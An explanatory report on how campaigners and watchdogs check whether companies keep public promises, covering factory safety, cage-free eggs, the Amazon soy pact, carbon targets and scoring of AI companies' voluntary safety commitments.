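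The companies made larger changes later. In June 2018 Kairos's chief executive said the company would not sell to the police. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a federal law governed it. Amazon barred the police from using its product for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guesses gender. The audits had given critics evidence, but because two years had passed and a national protest movement had begun, there is no way to say how much of this the audits caused. The first audit named IBM and Microsoft but not Amazon, yet all three made similar changes.

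### Factory safety after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Clothing brands and trade unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The brands agreed to accept independent inspections, help factories afford repairs and stop buying from any that refused to make them. The Accord was a contract, unlike a code of conduct, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. The unions brought two cases, and in 2018 one brand settled by agreeing to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. A group of mainly North American companies set up a separate programme that no union signed.

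The Accord's first inspections provided a baseline, and its inspectors returned to check on repairs. By 2020 the Accord was reporting that factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards first found. This is a much more direct check on safety than a wage survey, but the Accord compiled the figure itself and had no comparison group. Some factories would presumably have made repairs after such a disaster anyway, though it is hard to believe that most would have done so much without inspectors and the threat of losing their buyers.

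Grier and colleagues (2023) looked for side effects, using synthetic control as Makioka did. Mahmood and Powell, who co-wrote the study, say it found that the overall reaction to the disaster reduced employment in Bangladesh's garment industry by more than 28 per cent. The fall is relative to an estimate of employment without the disaster, so it doesn't mean that more than a quarter of existing workers lost their jobs.

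It also doesn't isolate the Accord's own effect, because Bangladesh sharply raised the minimum wage for garment workers in the same year, and some buyers may have left because of the disaster itself. Harrison and Scorse faced the same problem in Indonesia, but they could compare plants that were all subject to the same law. In Bangladesh, the agreements covered so much of the export industry that few similar factories remained for comparison.

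The result for jobs is close to Makioka's and far from Harrison and Scorse's, but the costs were different. Strengthening a building is a large expense that a small factory may not be able to pay, whereas a wage rise can come in stages. A binding agreement also prevents a company from quietly giving up when repairs become expensive, which helps safety but may make job losses more likely.

Mahmood and Powell argue that such losses matter because the alternatives are often worse. They collected wages from 62 press reports of sweatshops between 2011 and 2019. In Bangladesh, the average was $5.81 a day after adjusting for local prices, while more than half the population lived on less than $3.65. They had to assume a sixty-hour week, and the comparison is fair only for a worker who supports nobody else. Both work at a free-market institute and have a clear view on sweatshops, but their point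 holds even if their figures are rough. It doesn't settle whether the Accord was worthwhile, because that also depends on how many deaths and injuries the repairs prevented, which the employment study did not count.

### A checklist for claims of success

These questions apply to any claim that a campaign worked, including one about an AI company.

1. **What changed?** Look for something the company does, such as what it pays or how often its product is wrong. A new policy isn't enough.
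2. **Who measured it?** IBM's own figure for its new product was about a fifth of the one outsiders found.
3. **Is there a measurement from before the campaign?** If not, ask how bad things would have had to be for the claim to be true, as with Amazon's 49 per cent.
4. **What happened to similar companies that nobody targeted?** Check that they really were similar, and that they weren't changing for fear of being next.
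5. **What else happened at the same time?** If a law changed too, ask whether the campaigners are counting its effect as their own.
6. **Who has dropped out of the figures?** Closed factories, dismissed suppliers and withdrawn products can all make the average look better.
7. **What did the change cost, and who paid?** "No significant effect" may only mean that the study was too small to find one.
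8. **Has anyone looked again since?** The Indonesian figures stop in 1996, and Raji and Buolamwini ran their second test only months after the first audit came out.

Few campaigns will meet every condition. Organisers without a measurement from before the campaign can usually describe only current practice. If they have one but no similar companies to compare with, they can say that practice improved, but not how much of the improvement the campaign caused.

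## Following promises until they fall due

When a promise has a deadline, campaigners know when to check whether the company kept it. But the deadline may be ten years away, and by then the manager who made the promise may have left and the group that won it may be working on something else. Enough time has passed to see what happened to three kinds of promise: pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens, a pact among soy traders to protect the Amazon forest, and company targets for cutting carbon emissions.

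### Cage-free pledges

Many egg farms keep hens in wire cages that give each bird less space than a sheet of paper. Cage-free hens usually live in barns, which may be crowded, but they can walk about and spread their wings. Animal-welfare groups have mostly sought cage-free pledges one company at a time. They usually approach a company in private first and campaign in public if it refuses. Once a company pledges, they can show the pledge to that company's competitors.

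The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that the campaign group The Humane League founded in 2016, publishes a yearly count of how many companies have kept their cage-free egg pledges. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier, up from 89 per cent in the previous year's count (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, 2025). Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports that the count covered 1,147 companies, so about 1,055 had kept their pledges and about 90 had not.

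The count appears to include companies that finished late, so it measures how many pledges companies eventually kept rather than how many they kept on time.

Law may explain some of the pledges and compliance. The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones, and ten US states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that such laws, rather than campaigners' outreach, could have caused some of the increases in corporate commitments. For example, a company that sells eggs in California has to change its supply there whether or not it has made a pledge to The Humane League.

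The 92 per cent figure was correct for earlier pledges, but it does not cover the largest group, which fell due later. More than 1,000 pledges had 2025 deadlines, including pledges from over 100 global companies, according to Open Wing Alliance (2026). If companies kept half of 1,000 such pledges, the rate for the earlier and 2025 pledges combined would be about 72 per cent. The Humane League (2026) was still citing 92 per cent in May, months after the deadlines had passed.

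Some of the 2025 pledges have gone badly in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release from November, lists ten international companies that promised to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. None had confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 per cent of its US hotels complied with its pledge in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. At the hotels Marriott manages, cage-free eggs made up about 91 per cent of spending on eggs in the United States and 59 per cent in Greater China. Unilever reported 100 per cent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7 per cent, for 2023.

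A single worldwide average would have hidden most of this, so a campaign group that wins a global pledge should ask for figures by region from the first year. Fifteen global companies published them for the first time in the period Sarfas describes.

### How the denominator changes the result

The share of promises that companies keep depends on which promises are counted. Suppose 100 companies have pledges due this year, 60 report what they did, and 54 of those have complied. The compliance rate is 90% among the companies that reported, but 54% if the other 40 are counted as not having complied.

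| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the companies that reported have complied? | 54 / 60 | 90% |
| How many of all the companies are known to have complied? | 54 / 100 | 54% |
| How many could have complied at most? | (54 + 40) / 100 | 94% |

A company's press office would cite the first figure and a critic the second. The 54 per cent is a minimum, because some of the forty silent companies may have complied without saying so. Their silence is still a bad sign, since a company that has spent money to keep a promise usually wants people to know. The clearest report would give all three counts: 54 companies complied, six did not and forty are unknown.

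The denominator can also shrink before anyone calculates the rate. Suppose another twenty companies had pledges due this year but deleted them from their websites last year. If the group makes its list from current websites, it will miss these companies. Including them would lower the known rate to 54 out of 120, or 45 per cent. A company that moves its deadline from 2025 to 2035 also drops out of the 2025 count, and it can't fail for another ten years. A group can prevent both problems by listing promises when companies make them and keeping the original deadlines.

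Counting companies also gives a small café chain the same weight as a supermarket. If 92 companies each buy a million eggs a year and have gone cage-free, while eight others each buy twenty million and have not, the fulfilment rate is 92 per cent, but only 37 per cent of the eggs are cage-free.

### What campaigners do after the deadline

In January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance named nine restaurant companies, including Krispy Kreme, Shake Shack and Inspire Brands, that had not announced meeting their 2025 deadlines. The alliance said in its release that they were still buying eggs from caged hens. A company's failure to report doesn't prove this, though it may well be true.

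The Humane League followed with lists of US catering companies in May and food manufacturers in August. The second list, in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026), separates several kinds of failure. HP Hood, Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had removed their policies, while Ruiz Foods still had a policy, but its scope was unclear and the company did not report on it. The list also names companies that had kept their promises, such as Hershey and Danone. Praising them takes the group little effort and makes it harder for the other companies to claim that the promises were impossible to keep.

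Supermarkets have faced the same pressure. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* accuses the US grocery chain of missing its own 2025 deadline. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* asks supporters to message managers at six companies, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, that it says are abandoning their pledges. In October, more than fifty people gathered in Bangkok to press the ten companies in the Asian campaign.

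The companies have mostly responded by changing the promise:

- Unilever said that it would end its commitment to go fully cage-free worldwide. A year earlier, the alliance had praised it for its progress.
- Kraft Heinz issued a policy in September 2026 that promises cage-free eggs in North America and Europe. Elsewhere, it will only "monitor" whether they are available and affordable.
- Sodexo extended its timeline to as late as 2035 in countries where the supply is still developing.
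- Radisson said that it would concentrate on carrying out the change rather than set new public deadlines where it saw no credible way to meet them.

Some of these companies may have a supply problem. Mukha (2026), in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China*, reports that most of the businesses that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not delivered them. A hotel can't buy eggs that no nearby farm produces. But a company that promised in 2016 had nine years to place long-term orders, and farmers are more likely to build cage-free barns when buyers have committed to buying the eggs.

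Campaigners in Asia therefore also work with egg producers to increase supply. The caterer Compass Group has said it will use "impact incentives", under which a company pays towards cage-free farming in a market where it can't easily buy the eggs itself. Aramark then did the same. This could help hens sooner than waiting for a local supplier, but the company's own kitchens may keep using eggs from caged hens. A watchdog should count such payments separately, because the original promise was about what the company buys.

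Inspire Brands was on the January list and was again among the ten companies in November. Ten months after being named, it still had not reported success in Asia. One company is weak evidence of whether naming works, and nobody has yet compared companies on these lists with similar ones that campaigners left off.

### How many hens are out of cages

Campaigners seek pledges to get hens out of cages, so the share of hens that are cage-free is a useful check on whether companies keep their promises. In the United States, fewer than one hen in ten was cage-free in 2015. The share was 45.7 per cent by August 2025 and about 48 per cent in May 2026, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. A US Department of Agriculture report (USDA, 2026) put the number of cage-free hens at roughly 149 million at the start of July, including 22 million organic hens.

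This is a large change in practice, and farm figures are better evidence of it than company announcements. But the figures can't show how much of the change the pledges caused, because state laws also encouraged it and producers may have built barns in response to both.

The cage-free share can also rise without any fall in the number of caged hens. Vesper, which sells food price data, reports an average of 150.7 million cage-free hens in August 2026, over 10 per cent more than a year before. Their share of the flock rose by only about two percentage points because the whole flock had grown. The rounded figures imply roughly 163 million caged hens in both years, so for that year at least, the additional cage-free hens seem to have added to the flock instead of replacing caged ones.

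Vesper thinks the growth in cage-free hens is levelling off. If so, the companies that missed their deadlines may be the ones least willing to pay more for eggs, and campaigners will find the rest of the market harder to change.

### The Amazon soy pact

Under the Amazon soy moratorium, which began in 2006, companies promised not to buy soybeans from land in the Brazilian Amazon cleared after a fixed date. That date was originally in 2006, but the parties later moved it to July 2008, in line with Brazil's forest law. Farmers who had cleared forest between the two dates could then sell to those companies again.

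Like a rule about fire doors, the promise covered something outsiders could check. Satellite images show where forest has disappeared since the cut-off and whether soy now grows there, so the traders can refuse the crop from any such farm. Having few buyers to watch also helped. Global Canopy's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* says that five traders handled almost 60 per cent of the soy grown in the Amazon, and that more than 80 per cent of the crop went abroad. A farmer whom all five refused would have struggled to sell elsewhere.

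Soterroni's *Weakening The Soy Moratorium In Brazil* calls the pact one of the most effective voluntary agreements of its kind for separating soy from direct deforestation. Soy can still cause deforestation indirectly, because the pact allows farmers to buy old cattle pasture, and the rancher who sold it can then clear new forest somewhere else.

Reputation is also a poor measure of how much forest the pact saved. Brazil tightened enforcement of its forest laws in the same period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the pact's effect. A better test compares land that suits soy with land that doesn't, in both the Amazon and the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna that the pact did not cover.

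With invented numbers, suppose the share of forest that farmers clear each year changes as follows.

| Land | Before the pact | After the pact | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, suits soy | 3.0% | 1.0% | −2.0 points |
| Amazon, does not suit soy | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 point |
| Cerrado, suits soy | 3.0% | 2.5% | −0.5 points |
| Cerrado, does not suit soy | 2.0% | 1.8% | −0.2 points |

In the Amazon, clearing fell by 1.0 point more on land that suits soy than on other land. In the Cerrado, where there was no pact, the same gap was 0.3 points, perhaps because soy prices had dropped. The pact's estimated effect is the difference between these two gaps, 0.7 points a year, which economists call a triple difference. The estimate would overstate the benefit if the pact pushed soy farmers into clearing the Cerrado instead, because the pact would then have increased clearing in the comparison area.

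Nearly twenty years after it began, the pact lost its main supporters. In 2024 the state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, passed a law to withdraw tax benefits from companies that had signed the pact. Brazil's supreme court blocked the law at first but let it take effect in January 2026. On 5 January the state government announced that Abiove, the trade association for the largest soy traders, was leaving the pact along with many of its members. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* calls the tax change a key factor. Poultry World's *Grain traders abandon Soy Moratorium as tax incentives end* reports that twenty institutions left that day.

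Abiove gives a milder account in *ABIOVE responded to 'Retreat or respect?' report*, published by Business and Human Rights Centre, saying that it has "initiated steps to withdraw" and that the pact had fulfilled its historic role. The environmental group WWF, however, accused the companies of consciously undermining the pact, according to *Traders look to leave Brazil soy moratorium* (Best, 2026).

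AP's *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* described the withdrawals as a threat to the pact's survival. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Brazil* (2026) relayed a warning, made within a month of the announcement, that Amazon deforestation might rise by 30 per cent. That forecast can be tested with the same satellites, provided someone keeps publishing which cleared land now grows soy.

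In the earlier shoe company model, a company keeps its promise as long as doing so costs less than the damage from breaking it. Mato Grosso's law made the promise more expensive to keep. The traders could withdraw openly and cite the law, so they had no need to cheat in secret. The garment brands in Bangladesh, by contrast, had signed a contract under which unions could take them to arbitration.

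### Carbon targets due in 2020

Corporate climate targets are promises with a date and a number, but few people check whether companies meet them. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets for 2020, using data from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' own reports on their emissions. Each target had to run for more than three years and cover at least 80 per cent of the company's emissions from either its own operations or the energy it bought. On average, the companies had promised a cut of about 24 per cent.

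Of the 1,041 companies studied, 633 (61 per cent) met their targets, 88 (8 per cent) reported missing one, and 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting on the target before giving a final result. Finnair is an example of a company that stopped reporting. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found no mention of Finnair's 2020 target in the airline's financial statements for that year. The airline had two new targets instead, to halve its emissions roughly by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

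Of the 721 companies that reported a final result, 88 per cent met their targets. Another 320 companies had targets that vanished. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for those that had promised a cut in total emissions, and 63 per cent of them would have missed. If the same was true of all 320, about 72 per cent of the whole sample met their targets. Counting every vanished target as missed would lower that to 61 per cent.

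Some of the companies that stopped reporting had replaced the old target with a tougher one. On average, they had cut their emissions about as fast as the companies that met their targets, though they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances, since only 15 per cent happened in 2020.

The study may also slightly overstate how well companies did on their targets. It leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether, and it counts a company as a success if it met one target but silently dropped another.

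The failures drew little attention. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, all reporting success. Of the 88 companies that failed, 26 acknowledged it in their sustainability reports. The press covered only three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted the failure themselves. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that disappeared.

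They also found no general penalty. After a company missed its target, there was no significant change in its share price, in press sentiment about its environmental record, in the number of shareholder proposals on the environment or in its environmental ratings. The one exception was that MSCI, which rates companies for investors, gave lower ratings to companies that had missed easy targets. The study covered only 88 failures, which may be too few to reveal a small penalty. But companies had gained better press and ratings when they announced their targets, so they received most of the credit before they had cut anything.

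News coverage of their failures may have hurt two of the companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx. Over about two weeks around the articles, shares in Kraft Heinz did 5.8 per cent worse than expected and those in FedEx 4.2 per cent worse. Both companies also received shareholder proposals on the environment the next year. Shares can move that much for other reasons, and two cases are too few to show that the articles were to blame. If they were, the companies suffered for being honest, while those that quietly deleted their targets escaped. A watchdog can correct this by treating the unexplained disappearance of a target as worse than an admitted failure.

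### What the kept promises had in common

The promises that companies kept tended to have a date, a measurable quantity, an outside monitor, and a buyer or campaigner who came back to ask about them. A date and a quantity aren't enough on their own, since all 1,041 companies in the climate example had both and almost a third never reported a result. Companies whose emissions received more press coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. The soy pact had satellites and a handful of large buyers, and the cage-free pledges had campaigners who published a new count every year.

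These features may not be why the companies complied, because a company is more willing to accept a precise, monitored promise if it already knows it can keep it. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025) discusses this problem and cites an earlier finding that emissions fell more at companies whose targets were ambitious, ran for longer and limited total emissions instead of emissions per unit of output. But companies choose their own targets, so those that set demanding ones may have planned to cut emissions anyway.

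All four features can also fail when the cost rises, as it did for the soy traders. Shirley Lu, who co-wrote the climate study, told Trellis that emissions reporting needs agreed standards, legal enforcement and independent experts who discuss the results, as financial reporting has. Of these, campaigners are least able to provide legal enforcement themselves.

Campaigners can check progress before the deadline. Suppose the shoe company has fifty suppliers and promises that all of them will have working fire doors within five years. At a steady pace, thirty should be finished after three years. If only twelve are, the company is on course to finish twenty by the deadline. There may be a good explanation, such as a builder who starts on most of the factories in the fourth year, and campaigners can ask to see that contract. The companies whose climate targets disappeared had often been behind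 schedule while they were still reporting, and campaigners could have asked them why then.

The group should also save a dated copy of the promise on the day the company makes it, including the regions and suppliers it covers. The company may later remove the promise from its policy, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. If the shoe company later announces a more ambitious target for 2035, the group can still ask how many of the fifty factories have doors that open.

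## Scoring AI commitments from public documents

The White House commitments of 2023 contained no deadlines or quantities, and nobody was appointed to monitor them. Wang and colleagues still scored all sixteen companies that signed them, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A watchdog could use the same procedure on other vague promises. The researchers released enough of their evidence for readers to find its weak points.

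### From eight promises to thirty questions

Wang and colleagues wrote thirty indicators, with two to seven yes-or-no questions for each commitment, using the commitments' own wording. That wording was often too vague for a yes-or-no answer, so they also wrote a criterion for each indicator. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", which deal with misuse and harmful content. To score a point, a company has to name such a team and show that the team has the resources or authority to act on risks.

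The researchers then collected blog posts, technical reports, company policies and model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for and how it did in tests. For every company and indicator, they also asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might count, and read the pages it linked to. They didn't use leaks, press reports or outside tests. When a question was about a particular model, they looked at the company's most prominent one, such as OpenAI's o1.

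Scoring sixteen companies on thirty indicators required 480 yes-or-no decisions. Two of the researchers made all of them separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team discussed the other 117. This agreement, which Wang and colleagues call substantial, is weaker than it looks because about half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The team published a reason for each final score, usually with a reference.

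### Working out a score

The third commitment, on protecting model weights, has three indicators. These are the results for four of the companies.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company have security controls specifically for the weights? | Yes: secure research environments | Yes: measures including controls that need two people | No evidence | No evidence |
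| Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? | No evidence | Yes: its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions one | No evidence | No: it only states an intention |
| Can only staff who need the weights for their work reach them? | Yes: an internal system manages access | No: it describes access tools, but not for weights | Yes: access only for business purposes | No: it only states an intention |
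| Score | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) | 1/3 (33%) | 0/3 (0%) |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the same score but lost points for different things, which the percentages alone don't show. Google's point for access is also doubtful. Anthropic lost that point because its documents did not mention weights specifically, but the published reason for giving it to Google doesn't mention weights either.

A company's total is the number of yes answers divided by thirty.

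| Commitment | Questions | OpenAI | Apple | Average of all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 0 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 4 | 1 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 0 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made images and sound | 4 | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Reporting what models can and can't do | 7 | 5 | 1 | 64% |
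| Researching risks to society | 4 | 3 | 2 | 55% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 35% |
| Total | 30 | 25 (83.3%) | 4 (13.3%) | 53% |

OpenAI had the highest score and Apple the lowest. Apple signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while the other companies signed at least fifteen months before. Apple earned its four points for joining a government-run safety consortium, reporting what its models can do, publishing safety research and working on privacy.

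Wang and colleagues report an average of 53.3 per cent in the text of both versions of their paper, which matches the detailed table, where 256 of the 480 answers are yes. They give the average as 53 per cent in the abstract of the full paper and 54 per cent in the abstract of the conference version.

### Promises that did not apply

The two averages for model weights differ because of one company, Palantir. The abstract's figures, an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies with zero, count Palantir as a zero. The detailed table gives Palantir all three points automatically because the researchers don't consider it a developer of frontier models, the most advanced kind. That raises the average to 22.9 per cent and leaves ten companies with zero. Leaving Palantir out, which is probably fairest, gives about 18 per cent.

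Automatic points matter more for the promise to mark AI-made images and sound. Eight of the companies received all four points because their main models produced neither. The other eight averaged about 84 per cent, so automatic points don't fully explain the high score, but it doesn't measure how well the first eight keep the promise.

Companies received 36 of the 256 points for promises that did not apply to them. Removing those cases from both the points earned and the points possible leaves 220 out of 444, or about 50 per cent. The overall average hardly changes, but Inflection's score drops from 37 to 27 per cent, and Anthropic's lead over Google almost disappears.

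The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, were the six highest scorers, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 per cent for the others. Part of this gap comes from the two points each member received for sharing information through the forum. Without those two indicators, the gap falls only from 34 to about 30 percentage points, so most of it must have another cause. The members are also among the largest developers, and probably have more staff to write the documents that earn points.

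### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. Salesforce, for example, said it had run nineteen internal red-teaming exercises but got no point because it did not show that the exercises covered the required dangers. Google scored zero for security controls on its model weights, although it would be surprising if it had none.

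Only the promise on public reporting committed the companies to publishing what they did. A score of zero on that promise is closer to a breach than a zero on the others, because a report that nobody can find isn't public. But the promise may not have covered the model being scored. The researchers judged Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that may not have been powerful enough to fall under the July 2023 version that the company signed.

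A company can also have a good reason to keep quiet, since a full description of how it guards its weights would help someone trying to steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably say more without losing anything. A company can safely disclose that it has an insider-threat programme, for example, but it would get the same score for saying so whether or not the programme worked.

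The researchers were stricter with some companies than others. Cohere got a point for reporting its model's limitations because it listed the languages the model supports. OpenAI's document on o1 described several safety problems, but OpenAI got no point because the document wasn't a comprehensive account of the model's limitations. Given such judgements and the 117 initial disagreements, a gap of one or two points between companies, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, means very little.

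All thirty indicators also count equally. Joining the consortium, which every company had done, earned as many points as testing a model for its ability to help with biological weapons. Public reporting accounts for seven of the thirty indicators because the text of that commitment happened to divide into seven parts, while rewards for reporting flaws account for only two. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 49 per cent and Microsoft would overtake Google. Neither weighting is obviously right, so a scorer should check whether the main conclusion holds under both. Here it does, since OpenAI stays at the top and Apple at the bottom.

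Finally, the scores don't show what the companies would have done without the promises. The search covered actions since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, and some of the evidence is older. Meta's two points for working on society's greatest challenges rely on documents from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children relies on one from 2019. The commitments can't have caused the actions in those documents. Every company also reported what its models could do, which it would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

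Publishing the evidence for each decision lets readers find these faults and smaller ones. For example, in the summary table Scale AI gets a point for sharing information with other companies, but in the detailed reasons it does not. A watchdog that published only its grades might look more reliable, but readers would have no way to correct them.

### How to write promises that outsiders can score

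Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from the exercise.

1. **Make commitments precise.** The text should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
2. **Aim them at the right companies.** Palantir and OpenAI do different work, so they need different promises. The White House did this in its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft separate duties.
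3. **Let the public verify them.** A company could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that says what it did about each commitment, and what it changed because of it.

Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments and matched them with its actions. Such a page saves a scorer a lot of searching, but the company still decides what counts as a match. Meta, for example, said that publishing facts about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. The researchers disagreed because the promise was about information beyond what is already public.

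A drawback of the first recommendation is that some companies may refuse to sign a precise text. Sixteen companies signed the vague one, but if only six had signed a text with clear tests, outsiders would at least have known what those six had agreed to do.

The scores describe the companies as they were at the end of 2024. Later assessments cover other subjects, such as the companies' safety frameworks or, in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, how much developers disclose about their models, and don't update the 480 decisions. Updating them will require rereading the documents already used as well as looking for new ones. Anthropic's point for its insider-threat programme, for instance, relies on a policy that the company has since rewritten.

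### Tracking the Seoul promise

The promise companies made at Seoul in 2024 is easier to score because it required each of them to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies on that promise.

If a company had published no framework by the deadline, a scorer could say that it had missed the deadline, rather than just that evidence was missing. Only twelve developers had frameworks in December 2025, so at least four of the first sixteen signatories still had none.

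But a company could meet the deadline with two pages of good intentions. A scorer therefore also has to compare the framework with what the Seoul text says it should contain. Five questions cover the main points:

- Did the company publish a framework before 10 February 2025?
- Does it say what level of severe risk would be intolerable?
- Does it say how and when the company will test whether a model is close to that level?
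- Does it name the protections that the company will use to keep the risk below it?
- Does it say that the company will not develop or deploy a model if those protections are not enough?

Suppose one company published a framework in May 2025 that met every criterion except the deadline, and another published a vague one in January that met only the deadline. A single letter grade would combine timeliness and quality, and readers may disagree about how much each should count. Separate marks for date and content are better, because with a single grade, a company that eventually publishes a good framework may score the same as one that published on time.

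Scoring the content questions also requires a dated copy of each framework, in case the company weakens it later. Even a high grade shows only what the company wrote down, not whether it follows the framework when a model is ready for release.

### Asking the companies directly

Another approach is to ask companies what they have done. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tried this with an election accord that technology companies signed in Munich in February 2024. The signatories made eight commitments to limit deceptive AI content, including detecting it, labelling it and teaching the public about it.

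The companies had three chances to report, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them, and 85 per cent gave him some information. Fewer than half submitted an update for the accord's website that September. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for a statement, and twelve replied. A senator seems to get more answers than a non-profit, so a watchdog may do better if it can persuade a politician to send the questions.

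On average, companies addressed 66.4 per cent of the commitments, or about five of the eight. In their replies to Warner, they averaged 75 per cent, or six. CyberScoop's *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics* reported that policymakers and experts thought the companies were keeping some promises, failing on others, and not being open enough about their work.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates each commitment as "met," "partly met," or "not met or not reported." It also uses "not applicable," so a chip designer such as Arm gets neither credit nor blame on content moderation. This is clearer than the automatic points in the White House study. But about two-thirds of the "not met or not reported" ratings went to companies that sent no report, so that rating mostly reflects missing reports.

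The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so the ratings also depend on how well a company writes. Google's reply to Warner earned a "met" for public education because it listed specific projects, including €25 million for media literacy. Google's update for the accord's website earned only "partly met" for the same commitment because it described its support for media literacy in general terms. The Brennan Center combined the best ratings from all three reports to avoid penalising a company for one thin report, so a company can rate well with one well-written report even if the other two are poor.

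For companies that had signed the White House commitments, the December request also covered those commitments. The Brennan Center published the correspondence but did not rate these answers. Amazon (2025) said that it had worked with other companies on ways to test models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. This is close to the outside red-teaming that Wang and colleagues had found no evidence of at Amazon, but Amazon did not say that outsiders had tested its own models. On security, Amazon described how customers could encrypt their data but did not say how it protects its model weights from theft.

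Google's reply went through all eight commitments in order, which makes it easier to use, but much of it describes related work rather than what Google had promised. Under red-teaming, Google listed a $10 million fund for outside safety research alongside its own tests. Under information sharing, it cited a later promise, its signing of the Seoul commitments, as evidence that it had kept the original one.

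Inflection's answers were the most revealing. It had scored zero for protecting its weights, but in January 2025 it replied that it encrypted them and let only authorised staff handle them. If true, that would probably have earned it two of the three points. The claim is unverified, but so were most of the company statements that earned points in the study. Inflection also admitted that, eighteen months after promising external testing, it was still "exploring" ways to have independent experts test its models, which its public documents had not made clear. In 2023 it had said that it was commissioning outside experts for this, so a watchdog would have good reason to ask what had happened.

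The two methods therefore work best together. A watchdog can score the public documents first, then send each company a list of its zeros and ask for a link or a short answer to each. The request should state the deadline clearly. The Brennan Center asked for replies by "Monday, January 16th", but that date was a Thursday, and Arm had to ask which day it meant. When the answers arrive, the watchdog can publish them next to the original scores and mark which claims are supported by documents and which are supported only by the company's statement. Inflection's zero for protecting its weights would then become "the company says yes, with no document to support it".

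## Grading AI companies with a panel of experts

Yes-or-no scoring gives a thin safety policy the same point as a thorough one if both mention the right thing. Experts can tell the two apart, but readers then have to trust their judgment. The AI Safety Index relies on a panel of experts and is published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

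The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group as well as a watchdog. In a summary of the Index, it says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. The latest edition, Summer 2026, was published in July. At the start of December, the institute's home page still listed that edition and no newer one.

### How the panel reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Staff chose them mainly for their models' rankings on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continuing investment. They also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. This edition is the first to include the French company Mistral.

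For each company, the staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes mostly from public documents and news reports. The institute also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies seldom disclose, such as their whistleblowing rules and ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

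Seven reviewers graded the evidence, though not every reviewer graded every domain. Each reviewer gave a company a single letter for a whole domain, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), rather than scoring each indicator, and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. A written scale describes what each letter means, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

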